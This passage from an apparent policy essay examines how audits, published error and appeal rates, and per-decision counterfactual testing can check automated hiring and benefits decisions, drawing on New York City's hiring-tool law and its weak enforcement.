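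Few employers published audits or notices to candidates at first. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 and notices from 13.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that said it gave the score and an interview equal weight would not need an audit, even if another employer using the same software did. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs a score, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

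In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, but 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants, so the true ratios could be higher or lower. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.53, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.2, if it advanced them all. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead resembled the others, 28% could have been.

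Auditors could also leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data, and combine data from several employers. One audit used randomly generated scores for invented applicants. The rules do not settle whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024).

The law was meant to work without individual action, but enforcement depended on complaints, so applicants still had to notice a problem and report it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received few complaints by June 2025, its commissioner told the city council (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that the department had no expertise in AI and had received no new resources to develop it.

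The state comptroller then audited the department. When auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right office, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32 companies.

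The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It now has more money, more staff and a new data division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). But better enforcement would not fix the law's scope. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format, which would at least make missing and altered audits easier to spot.

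New York's weak record is evidence against letting deployers decide whether the law covers them and having the regulator wait for complaints. It is much weaker evidence against comparing groups, because New York has hardly tried this with complete data and a regulator that checks.

### Publishing the rates

Some deployers, such as American insurers and European platforms, already have to publish appeal or overturn rates. Acceptance rates are harder to find. The Home Office, for instance, could publish how often its officials accept its immigration tool's recommendations, and this wouldn't identify anyone.

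None of these rates measures how many decisions were wrong, so a publication rule should also require an error rate from a random sample. For the two imaginary benefits agencies with identical published rates, re-examining 100 refusals at each would almost certainly have shown which was less accurate.

Publishing only some of the rates could encourage agencies to manipulate them. An agency might lower its overturn rate by fighting harder against sound appeals, or its appeal rate by making the appeal form harder to find. An audited error rate is harder to improve without making better decisions, as long as the deployer doesn't choose the files or the auditor.

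The public also needs to know which systems exist. New York City's agencies report their algorithmic tools every year, and the March 2026 report listed a record number. But a state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). If an agency leaves a tool off the list, it will not publish the tool's error rate either.

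### Checking each hiring decision

Group comparisons don't identify which applicants a tool treated unfairly. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes testing every decision. The software replaces an applicant's protected characteristics, and details closely linked to them, with those of the most favoured group, then recalculates the score. If a rejected applicant would now advance, the software flags the case and lists the details responsible. Stewart's imaginary engineer Maria ran a similar test when she changed her graduation year, but under Barach's design the employer would run it, even for applicants who had never suspected unfair treatment.

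The test needs only two calculations per applicant, so people could concentrate on the cases it ranked highest. In Barach's evaluation, reviewing the highest-ranked 5% of decisions found 55% of the people the system had harmed, compared with 6% when files were chosen by group membership. If 100,000 decisions included 1,000 harmed applicants, reviewers would find about 550 of them in the 5,000 highest-ranked files, whereas a random 5,000 would contain about 50.

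The 55% is less impressive than it sounds. Barach counts people as harmed if changing their protected details would reverse the result, so the evaluation measures how well the method finds cases that fit its own definition. An independent investigator might disagree about many of them. Barach also tested the method on census records and criminal risk scores instead of real job applications. The method misses any stand-in for race or sex that nobody thought to list. Correcting the flagged decisions did not bring the groups to parity, because supposedly neutral qualifications were also linked to protected characteristics.

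A targeted search finds more mistakes of a known kind than a random sample does for the same effort. Reviewers can use a random sample to estimate how common all mistakes are, including kinds that nobody expected. An employer with time to read 5,000 files could read mostly flagged cases and still set aside 1,825 files for a random sample.

### Gaming, missing facts and the case for both rights

A company can prepare for an audit in ways it can't prepare for every customer. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that shows the auditor a fair model but uses a different one that matches it only on the cases the auditor inspected. Larger audits and stricter standards reduce the scope for this deception but don't eliminate it. The paper also cites a proof that no method of testing sufficiently flexible models from outside does better than picking cases at random.

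Auditors can make cheating harder by choosing which decisions to check only after the company has made them. They can also ask some of the people affected for the letters they received and compare these with the company's records. This can reveal falsified logs, because the company can't alter letters that people already have.

Contacting people would also help with honest mistakes, because an auditor who reads only the company's records may not notice when those records are wrong. Michigan's agency acknowledged that appeal hearings often brought out facts it had not known. People may also want to tell their side to someone who can change the result, and they can't do that if a re-examination never involves them, even when it ends in a refund.

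Audits and appeals therefore correct different mistakes. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people and appeals correct 100 of those refusals. The agency then audits a random sample, finds that a faulty wage calculation caused 60% of the mistakes, and reopens every case that used it. If the fault was equally common among the people who appealed, this corrects another 540 refusals. The remaining 360 people have problems specific to their own files, such as a lost document or an unusual job, and their best chance of getting the decision corrected is still a clear letter and an accessible appeal.

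Appeals and audits can also strengthen each other. Appeals can alert auditors to kinds of error that the records don't show, and people can use audit results to judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble. Michigan claimants would have had a much better reason to appeal if the agency had told them in its letters that 85% of the computer's fraud findings were not upheld on review. Agencies are unlikely to disclose such a figure voluntarily, so the law would have to require it.
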